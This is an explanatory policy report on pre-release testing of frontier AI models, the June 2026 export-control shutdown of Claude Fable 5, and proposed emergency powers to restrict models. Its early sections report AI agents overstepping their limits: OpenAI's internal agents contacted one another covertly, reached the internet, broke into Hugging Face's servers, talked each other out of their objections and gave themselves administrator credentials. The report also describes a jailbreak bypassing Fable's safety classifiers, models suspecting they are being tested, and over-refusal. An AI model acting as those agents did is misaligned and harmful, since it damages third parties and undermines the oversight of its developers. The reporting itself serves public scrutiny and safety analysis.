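UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. It resumed most of its testing around the end of September, after adding tighter network controls and live monitoring, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5.1, its strongest model for hacking at that point, on 1 September, during the pause. A government that depends on one test centre can lose that kind of testing when a new model arrives.

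Developers have had similar accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. Staff found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, when they were gathering transcripts for METR and noticed a set the search had missed.

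### Models that a release check never reaches

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the clearest example of what a release check misses when a company uses a model only internally.

In May and June OpenAI began training several research models that it did not intend to release. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how agents running these models found ways to leave messages for one another and reach the internet, although OpenAI had not allowed either in many of their training environments. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant it was, and OpenAI restarted its hacking tests after repairing the affected system.

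One of those tests had 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Agents that were stuck got back in touch with one another and searched for answers on other companies' systems. On 11 July they began breaking into Hugging Face's servers. Some agents recognised that this was wrong and refused to take part, while others dropped their objections when another agent told them to go ahead.

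*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) puts the number of agents involved at about 1,200 between 7 and 13 July, while other accounts give about 700.

OpenAI's own security alert did not come until 19 July. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to part of its research systems. That day, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a second internal model used material left by earlier agents to create new administrator credentials for itself.

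GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July, with the administration's approval. Two days later, agents running mostly on a different model of comparable size were inside Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI had no plans to release that model, so a check before release would not have covered it, however well officials tested GPT-5.6.

Testing the finished product would also have given a misleading picture of what was happening inside the company. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software surrounding its public ChatGPT service could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure in this test. Its researchers were working without those protections, and without the monitoring of written reasoning that OpenAI used on many of its training runs. According to OpenAI, its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

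Other companies also keep strong models for internal use. When Anthropic prepared its August risk report, its most capable model was an unreleased one, called Model 2 in the report and slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Internal models can affect the pace of research as well as security. Mowshowitz cites METR's estimate that AI is speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as three. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

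METR had much wider access for that review than for the one in October. It had also assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in a pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Companies can therefore let outsiders examine internal use without waiting for a release. In October 2026, UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* also acknowledged that risks now emerge earlier, during development. AISI proposed to help companies develop better practices but did not ask for powers to enforce them.

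### What imperfect tests are good for

Supporters of pre-release testing can accept all of this and still want the tests, because officials can learn about a new ability and warn defenders without certifying that the model is safe.

The evidence is strongest that testing can find a model's abilities, as in the tests of Mythos Preview and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Testers may underestimate a model because they used the wrong tools or stopped too soon, but a successful attack in a simulation shows that the model can carry out that attack. The repairs made in 2025 are equally strong evidence that testers can find faults worth fixing.

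Some evidence supports the claim that testing gives defenders time, though not much. With Mythos Preview, defenders had about a month before OpenAI matched it, and Anthropic gave them that head start, not government testers. The comparison between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 suggests that defenders may have around half a year before an equally capable model is free to download, but it covers overall ability, and the gap in hacking ability may differ. A month is long enough to fix urgent flaws in widely used software, but probably too short for a hospital or a water company that still has to find out which of its machines are affected.

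Tests are much weaker evidence that a model will behave well. Good behaviour in a test means little if the model nearly always suspects that it is being tested. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after the summer's incidents, which its earlier tests had not led it to do.

Checks on a model should also continue after its release. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

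## What happened when the US government objected to a release?

In June 2026 the US government restricted two releases of frontier models that their developers considered ready for the public. Three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the government ordered it to cut off foreign users of both models. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners. Officials had seen both companies' models before release.

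### The launch and the bypass

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, as are the later 5.1 versions. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead. Mythos 5 does not have the hacking filter, and Anthropic offered it only to organisations already using Mythos Preview to secure software.

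In the weeks before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), nobody found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. But Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), disclosed that UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief testing window, and that it was probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely.

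Anthropic launched both models on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the flaw with White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else.

Accounts of the next day differ. In the administration's version, reported in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), officials checked Amazon's findings with the NSA, felt they had "proof", and urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for more time and information but did not promise to withdraw it. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, said Amodei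 had refused to fix or withdraw the model. Both accounts could describe the same conversation, since a request for more time would sound like a refusal to officials who wanted the model withdrawn that day. Anthropic says the government gave it only spoken evidence of a narrow bypass.

It is also unclear where the reported 90-minute deadline came from. The law firm HSF Kramer attributes it to the Commerce Department's directive. But Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source on Anthropic's side who said the company heard about the deadline before the letter came. Anthropic says the letter took effect immediately, so the deadline probably came from the earlier warning.

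### The shutdown of 12 June

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to Bloomberg's account of the text in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

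The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Fable's users lost access by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick may have intended the ban, a rule about foreigners, to withdraw the model from Americans as well. When Amodei told him that the ban meant Anthropic couldn't have the model out, Lutnick replied, "That's the point," according to a reporter's post on the site Backlist.

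### How serious the bypass was

Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable, but Anthropic described something much smaller. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says Amazon's researchers got the model to identify a number of software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models. Anthropic sets Fable's filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a small failure doesn't immediately expose something dangerous. It argues that Amazon's method only got requests of this probably harmless kind past the filters.

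Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models it had compared, so others have something to check. The administration's case is harder to judge, because the letter gave no evidence and the officials who claimed to have proof did not say publicly what it was.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI, S&P Global (2026) reported. Yet Anthropic says CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had supposedly justified the order. CAISI could still have considered one gap serious,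 but the public cannot tell whether it did.

### Eighteen days of negotiation

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. By then, security professionals were asking the government to lift the order, in an open letter that more than 120 people signed, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time and to reconsider the licence requirement if circumstances changed.

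The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. S&P Global calls this a partial reversal, while Anthropic and a later letter from five senators describe a full one. S&P Global may call it partial because Mythos 5 was still available only to a set of American organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed adding others.

During the negotiations, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and a lot of computing power for government testing and research.

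### How export law came to apply to a model

American export controls cover technology and software as well as physical goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for something it could do without one before. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a regulation. Kessler told the committee that such a letter also doesn't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, and that this one went through no interagency review.

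The bureau had mostly used these letters to stop companies selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the scope of the letter to Anthropic unprecedented, because the letter covered every foreign national and a product that had been under no export restriction.

The letter relied on the idea of a deemed export to cover foreigners inside the United States. If a company in California releases controlled technology to a French engineer working there, the law treats this as an export to France. Lutnick therefore had to treat a foreigner's use of Fable as a release of its technology to that person.

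There is a respectable case that this was lawful. Loveless sets it out from an export lawyer's point of view in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. On this view, export controls have always covered intangible technology, and a frontier model is the kind of civilian product with military uses that they exist to govern. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal framework plausible on its face. A model's weights are clearly technology, and the regulations also cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might include instructions a model gives for a cyberattack. The government could add that rivals can use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities from its answers, a danger Anthropic itself has often warned about.

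But customers never receive the weights. They send a question to Anthropic's computers and get an answer back. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the model's technology. The bureau has classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. Its definition of a deemed export also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. It does so even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from object code, a process that distillation resembles.

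Rozenshtein also notes that in January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote access to controlled American technology, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered that access.

The provisions Lutnick cited raise further doubts. One deals with military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter applied equally to people from other countries, such as a Canadian lawyer. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technology. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process they understood this provision to require. In their letter, published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026), they also asked whether other companies' models had the same ability and whether officials had judged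 all the models by the same standard.

The order's legal basis was therefore strongest for Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom work directly with the weights, and weakest for ordinary customers, who made up nearly all the people it affected.

### The Legion suit

Anthropic negotiated instead of challenging the order in court, but one of its customers did challenge it. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued in federal court in Washington, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

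Legion argued that the order went beyond what the export-control statute and the law on emergency economic powers allow. It also argued that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some controls on foreign trade.

Legion dropped the case after its foreign staff regained access. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, still says the dispute is about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The suit did not settle that question. If future orders are also short-lived, affected customers may have trouble getting a ruling before the harm ends.

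### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a limited group on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned and while Fable was still offline. HSF Kramer, citing press reports, says the administration wanted time to examine security concerns. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes the first users as a short list of government-approved partners.

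These accounts describe a request without naming a law behind it. Officials don't need legal authority to ask a company for something, but OpenAI had just seen the government shut down its main competitor's best model. OpenAI complied, though according to Axios it called such government reviews unsustainable.

On 3 August five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain both cases (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They asked what legal authority officials relied on when telling a developer, even informally, to change a model, especially if the officials also raised the possibility of export controls. They also asked how a company could answer the evidence against it or appeal.

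The request to OpenAI did less damage than the order to Anthropic because it came before the general release on 9 July. Customers waited about two weeks for a new product, but nobody had to rebuild a business that depended on it.

### Why the preview did not prevent the clash

If government testers had found Amazon's method before 9 June, Anthropic could have trained the new classifier before the launch. But such tests always miss some weaknesses, so a preview doesn't settle what the government should do when someone finds one after release.

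Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to decide how serious such a discovery was. After the shutdown, Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's method would score low on the first measure. Officials would need to test a company's scores, since it might understate the severity of jailbreaks in its own product, but both sides would be using the same criteria.

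Anthropic had also cooperated with officials before the launch, but this did not protect it. Some observers suspected the government was singling out the company because of a separate dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. That dispute had led the Pentagon to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A judge found the label unlawful in August (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026), but a divided appeals court sided with the Pentagon in September (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skills. This doesn't prove retaliation, but without a published standard, Anthropic had no good way to show that officials were treating it differently.

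Kessler explicitly linked the voluntary scheme to export controls. Asked how the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in Trump's June order. A sensible developer thinking of declining a preview will now also consider how the bureau might respond.

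### Whether the powers worked

The episode can also look like a success. Officials received a warning about a powerful hacking model and had it offline the next day, whereas new legislation would have taken far longer. Anthropic fixed the reported flaw and offered closer cooperation, and the government lifted the controls after 18 days. HSF Kramer suggests that companies in Anthropic's position may get faster and better results by negotiating than by going to court.

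The order gave the government bargaining power. Anthropic was already willing to share models with officials, but it went further by promising staff and computing power. It also developed a fix quickly, though it might have done so without a shutdown.

The evidence that the order made anyone safer is much weaker. If Anthropic's comparison is right, an attacker who lost access to Fable on 12 June could have done the same work the same day with several other models. Anthropic says it was already blocking access from American adversaries, so the order mainly extended the block to people in allied countries and foreigners in the United States.

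It also cut off the organisations using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in important software for at least two weeks. Rozenshtein warned that a ban on foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. As RUSI points out, the episode showed allied governments that they could lose a frontier model overnight if Washington wished. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it can collect users' nationality. That might let it keep Americans connected under a future order, but it would not help anyone else.

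The settlement was also less complete than the 18 days suggest. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called it a "fragile truce". In August the senators were still asking what standard the government would apply to the next model. They also reported that shares in a Chinese AI laboratory under American trade restrictions had roughly doubled after the shutdown. The rise suggests that investors expected some customers to switch, though it doesn't show that any did.

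More cautious filters can also weaken defenders. The senators wrote that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate a July break-in by OpenAI's agents because American frontier models refused too many of the necessary requests.

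## What emergency powers have been proposed, and how would they work?

The Commerce Department improvised an emergency power in June 2026 when it imposed export controls that took Claude Fable 5 offline. It gave Anthropic no written reasons, no hearing and no end date for the restriction. Several American proposals would create a power designed for emergencies, and the European Commission already has a power that could be used in one.

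A law creating an emergency power has to specify who can use it, what kind of danger justifies using it, and how near and how certain that danger must be. It also has to specify whether the power covers only a model's release or also its training and internal deployment, how long an order lasts, and who reviews it. These choices affect one another. Officials can reasonably act on weaker evidence if the order expires soon, and a quick decision by one person is easier to accept if a judge will review it within days.

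### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in July 2026. Most of the bill concerns disclosure and outside checks. According to the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, large developers would register with the Commerce Department, publish a safety framework and hire an auditor each year to check that they follow it. All frontier developers would publish a report when they deploy a new model, and report critical safety incidents. The largest would also need a private evaluator, licensed by Commerce, to judge whether their safeguards are good enough that their models' benefits outweigh the catastrophic risks. Violations of these duties could bring penalties of up to $1 million a day. The bill would also displace some state laws.

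The emergency power in Section 8 of the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The U.S. House text defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or by evading control. The bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the Secretary could not use Section 8 against a dangerous model trained with less computation.

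The Secretary could issue a narrow order that restricts a model only for certain users or purposes, or that lets a company sell it as long as a particular safeguard stays on. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model and any later model trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid it by distilling the model into a new one.

Every case would begin with a provisional order, for which the Secretary needs only a preliminary determination. The developer must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard, unless the danger is too imminent. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold one and decide. Officials must show the developer all the information they relied on and prove that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A provisional order lapses after 45 days or seven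 days after the hearing decision, whichever comes first. The Secretary cannot issue another on the same facts.

The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional order is in force. The final order requires a written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons. If the department has published testing methods that bear on the danger, the Secretary must also apply them and attach the results. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, and the bill does not limit the number of renewals, but each one requires a new finding based on current facts.

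Before a final order, a developer can sue only on constitutional grounds. Once the order is final, the federal district court in Washington must set a schedule within ten days of a lawsuit, but the restriction stays in force unless the judge suspends it. The judge can overturn it only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, and judges applying that standard usually defer to the department on technical questions.

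The controls on Fable lasted 18 days. If a provisional order lasted that long and no final order followed, no court could ever examine the evidence for it. The Secretary must send every order to four congressional committees within three days. The Secretary must also publish final orders but doesn't have to publish provisional ones, so the public might not hear of a provisional order.

A developer that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

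Section 8 would also be the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any other measure taken for that reason. This would help a company in Anthropic's position in June, but if officials said they were keeping technology away from foreign militaries, the developer would have to show that fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of their real motive.

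Like every bill in this Congress, the FRONTIER Act will die in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

### Anthropic's framework of June 2026

A month before the bill appeared, Anthropic had asked for the government to have the power to stop dangerous models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Amodei, compared frontier models to airplanes, which must pass safety tests before they carry passengers. He wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release because of hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could make the other dangers worse. Anthropic's summary, under the same title, called for more authority than current law or the proposals then in Congress would give.

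Anthropic's full framework was less definite and offered legislators a set of options they could combine. In one, an agency could act if a developer had not completed the required reports and evaluations, or if its evaluator was unqualified, not independent, or given too little time or access. The agency could also act if the developer's own assessment or the independent one found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer fixed the problems or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

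Anthropic also suggested ways to prevent abuse. Legislators could forbid the agency to act on its own opinion of a model's risk and require it to hold equally capable models to the same standard. They could also make it go to court for every remedy, but let it impose a temporary restriction if the danger was imminent. The restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Under that option, the agency would need to prove imminence only to act before the court ruled, not to win its case.

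The framework does not mention halting a training run, and it is unclear whether its limits on deployment would apply to a model that only the developer's staff use.

### The leaked draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

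Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a danger to the Commerce Department. Commerce would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to stop the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. The developer could pay the evaluator as long as this did not compromise the evaluator's independence. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson saying the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework".

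That is only partly true. The framework offered court enforcement as one option among several, and would have let an agency act on a significant risk that was not yet imminent. It also suggested licensing evaluators, whereas the draft would let them certify themselves. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it would arguably make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today.

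The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. A judge who had already found an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths would presumably have that harm in mind, but telling the judge to consider only the harm from blocking the model could still affect a close case.

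Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The Commerce Department would have no power to set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute on AI auditing, said that a law displacing state rules should at least create a federal system that can change over time. Hashim did consider the draft's provisions on security, containment failures and automated research better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

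Hashim attributed the draft's caution to the Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic, which had lost its best model overnight and had good reason to want a judge involved. But the same procedure would also protect a less careful developer with a more dangerous model.

Gold (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the criticism left Anthropic "on the defensive". Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other complaints, but did not promise to drop the court petition. Anthropic does not appear to have published a revised bill by early December.

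### Amodei's proposals of November 2026

In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law for frontier developers that went further than the draft bill. It would require a risk assessment whenever a company began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, with outside testing and evaluators working inside the company.

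Under Amodei's proposal, the government could block training, internal deployment or release if it posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". The law could also block models that reached set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Amodei wanted a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions. That sounds closer to the FRONTIER Act than to the October draft, although the process could still include a court.

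Under the essay's newest idea, developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. The wait would not depend on anyone finding an emergency, and an agency could make it much longer. Amodei wants to prevent models from designing their successors, which then design their own, without people understanding or controlling the process.

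Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will try a 14-day version of this wait itself. It has also delayed the main training stage of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland projected that a 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months, assuming the wait applies to every small improvement. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. These are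 medians from a model with very wide uncertainty.

Lifland also supported the power to block models, but doubted that any procedure could avoid disputed judgments while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

### The European Commission's powers

Article 93 of the AI Act already gives the EU power to restrict models. The Commission can ask a developer to bring a general-purpose model into compliance, restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It can also ask the developer to reduce a systemic risk if the Commission's own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. A developer that refuses faces the fine described earlier.

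Under the Act, a systemic risk includes reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety or security that can spread widely. The Act does not require the risk to be imminent or set a minimum number of deaths. Article 93 sets no time limit on a restriction.

The procedure seems better suited to a long negotiation than to an emergency. The Commission can begin with a structured dialogue and make a developer's promises binding. The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure, though the Commission can shorten this in urgent cases. These powers may not cover internal models, since it is unclear whether the Act does.

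| Design | Who decides | Must the danger be imminent? | What can they stop? | Time limit | Court's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Yes | Training, internal use, release | 45 days, then 90, renewable | Reviews final orders |
| Anthropic's framework, June | An agency or a court | Only for a temporary restriction before a ruling, under one option | Mainly deployment | Depends on the option | Decides or reviews, depending on the option |
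| Anthropic's draft bill, October | Federal judge | Yes | Release or use | Not reported | Decides first |
| Amodei's essay, November | Government, through an administrative process | No | Training, internal use, release | Not specified | Not specified |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | No | Availability on the EU market | None | EU courts can review decisions |

### A dangerous finding on day 25

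Suppose a developer gives officials 30 days of access to a new model, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and plans to release it on day 31. On day 25, testers find that even with its safeguards on, the model can guide a moderately skilled hacker through an attack on a regional power grid. They think the attack could cause more than $1 billion in damage. No attack is under way, and officials don't know of anyone planning one.

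Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed evaluator who judged the danger imminent would have to tell the Secretary by day 28. The Secretary could give the company two days to repair its safeguards and, if it failed, issue a provisional order on day 30. If the company waited until day 40 to request a hearing, the decision would be due by day 70 and the provisional order would lapse on day 75. A final order issued on day 74 could keep the model off the market until day 164 without renewal. The company could end the dispute sooner by fixing the safeguards.

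All of this depends on whether the danger counts as imminent before anyone plans an attack. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material chance of harm. The Secretary could therefore argue that the risk is impending, because that chance will exist as soon as the public gets the model tomorrow. The company could reply that this makes "imminent" almost meaningless, because any sufficiently dangerous model would qualify the day before its release. On the company's reading, the Secretary would have to wait for signs of an actual attack.

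The Secretary's reading fits the words better. It would also prevail at first, because no court could rule on the question until there was a final order.

Under Anthropic's October draft, the judge would have to decide what "imminent" means before the government could stop a release. If the attack itself had to be imminent, Commerce would lose and the company could release the model on day 31. Even if only the risk had to be imminent, an evaluator who took the full 72 hours would leave Commerce only three days to prepare a case and win an order.

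Under the June framework, by contrast, the agency could go to court whether or not an attack was near, because the evaluator has found a significant risk despite the safeguards. But a lawsuit might last well beyond day 31. Under the option that allows temporary restrictions, whether the agency could keep the model off the market in the meantime would depend on how "imminent" was interpreted.

Under Amodei's November proposal, officials could block the release if they considered the risk unacceptable and their procedure was fast enough. If the waiting period began on day 1, the developer could not use the model to improve its successor until about day 60 or 90, whatever the testers found. But the wait would not stop customers from getting the model on day 31.

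In Europe, the Commission would first need an evaluation of its own or another ground for acting. If it already had such a ground and gave the developer ten working days to respond from day 25, it could act on about day 39, eight days after the release. To act sooner, it would have to show that the matter was urgent. The closeness of the danger therefore matters in Europe too, but it affects the procedure rather than whether the Commission has the power to act.

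### What should "imminent" mean?

Officials can see many dangers coming, but a model that helps people attack power grids may be on the market for a year without incident and then cause a disaster within hours. Nobody knows in advance when an attacker will use the model, even though the developer knows when it will be released.

Suppose that after a model's release, the chance of an attack that would cost $5 billion is 1% each month. Few people would call such an attack imminent, but the expected damage is $50 million a month, or about $600 million over a year. A two-week delay to repair the safeguards could easily be worthwhile, but a law that required signs of an attack would rule it out.

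One solution is to define a danger as imminent when waiting would leave officials unable to prevent the harm. If a model runs on the developer's computers, officials could sometimes wait for better evidence, because the developer can still switch it off. They would have to act on an open-weight model before anyone could download it. The FRONTIER Act treats the release of weights as a substantial change that calls for a new risk assessment, but its definition of imminence does not distinguish between open-weight models and those kept on the developer's computers.

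A broader definition makes it more important to prove that the danger is serious. Otherwise officials could stop almost any advanced model by pointing out that someone might misuse it after release.

### Acting too late and acting wrongly

If officials must wait for a catastrophe on the scale these bills describe, they could also be unable to act on serious incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which caused no deaths or physical damage. To use Section 8 in that case, the Secretary would have had to find that OpenAI's agents might foreseeably do far more harm. A power to order smaller, temporary fixes would suit such a case better, provided officials couldn't use it to stop every model with a security flaw.

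A mistaken order could also do harm. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A provisional order under Section 8 could last 45 days, slightly longer than Anthropic's delay, and it would rest on a preliminary judgment that a court might never review. A narrow order would do less damage, since a company could keep selling the model for other purposes while it fixed one safeguard.

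The June shutdown of an Anthropic model made the danger of political abuse concrete. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who favour light regulation, argued that even readers who dislike Anthropic's politics should object to "this escalation of government intervention", according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (2026). The left-leaning Center for American Progress also warned against letting any president control frontier AI alone, but wanted Congress to create a temporary, clearly limited power to restrict models. In *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Hendrix (2026) took the shutdown as evidence that companies and officials need more stable rules.

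Section 8 has protections against abuse, including written reasons, access to the government's evidence and notice to Congress. But the Secretary, a member of the president's cabinet, makes the accusation and either decides the hearing or chooses the officer who conducts it. The Secretary must consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security but can overrule that official.

The section also lacks the equal-treatment rule in Anthropic's framework. That rule might have mattered in June, when Anthropic said that several other models could do what Fable had done. A court can treat unexplained favouritism as arbitrary, but only once there is a final order. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk might not help a company in Anthropic's position either, because it excludes information the public can already get elsewhere, but not information whose only other source is another AI model.

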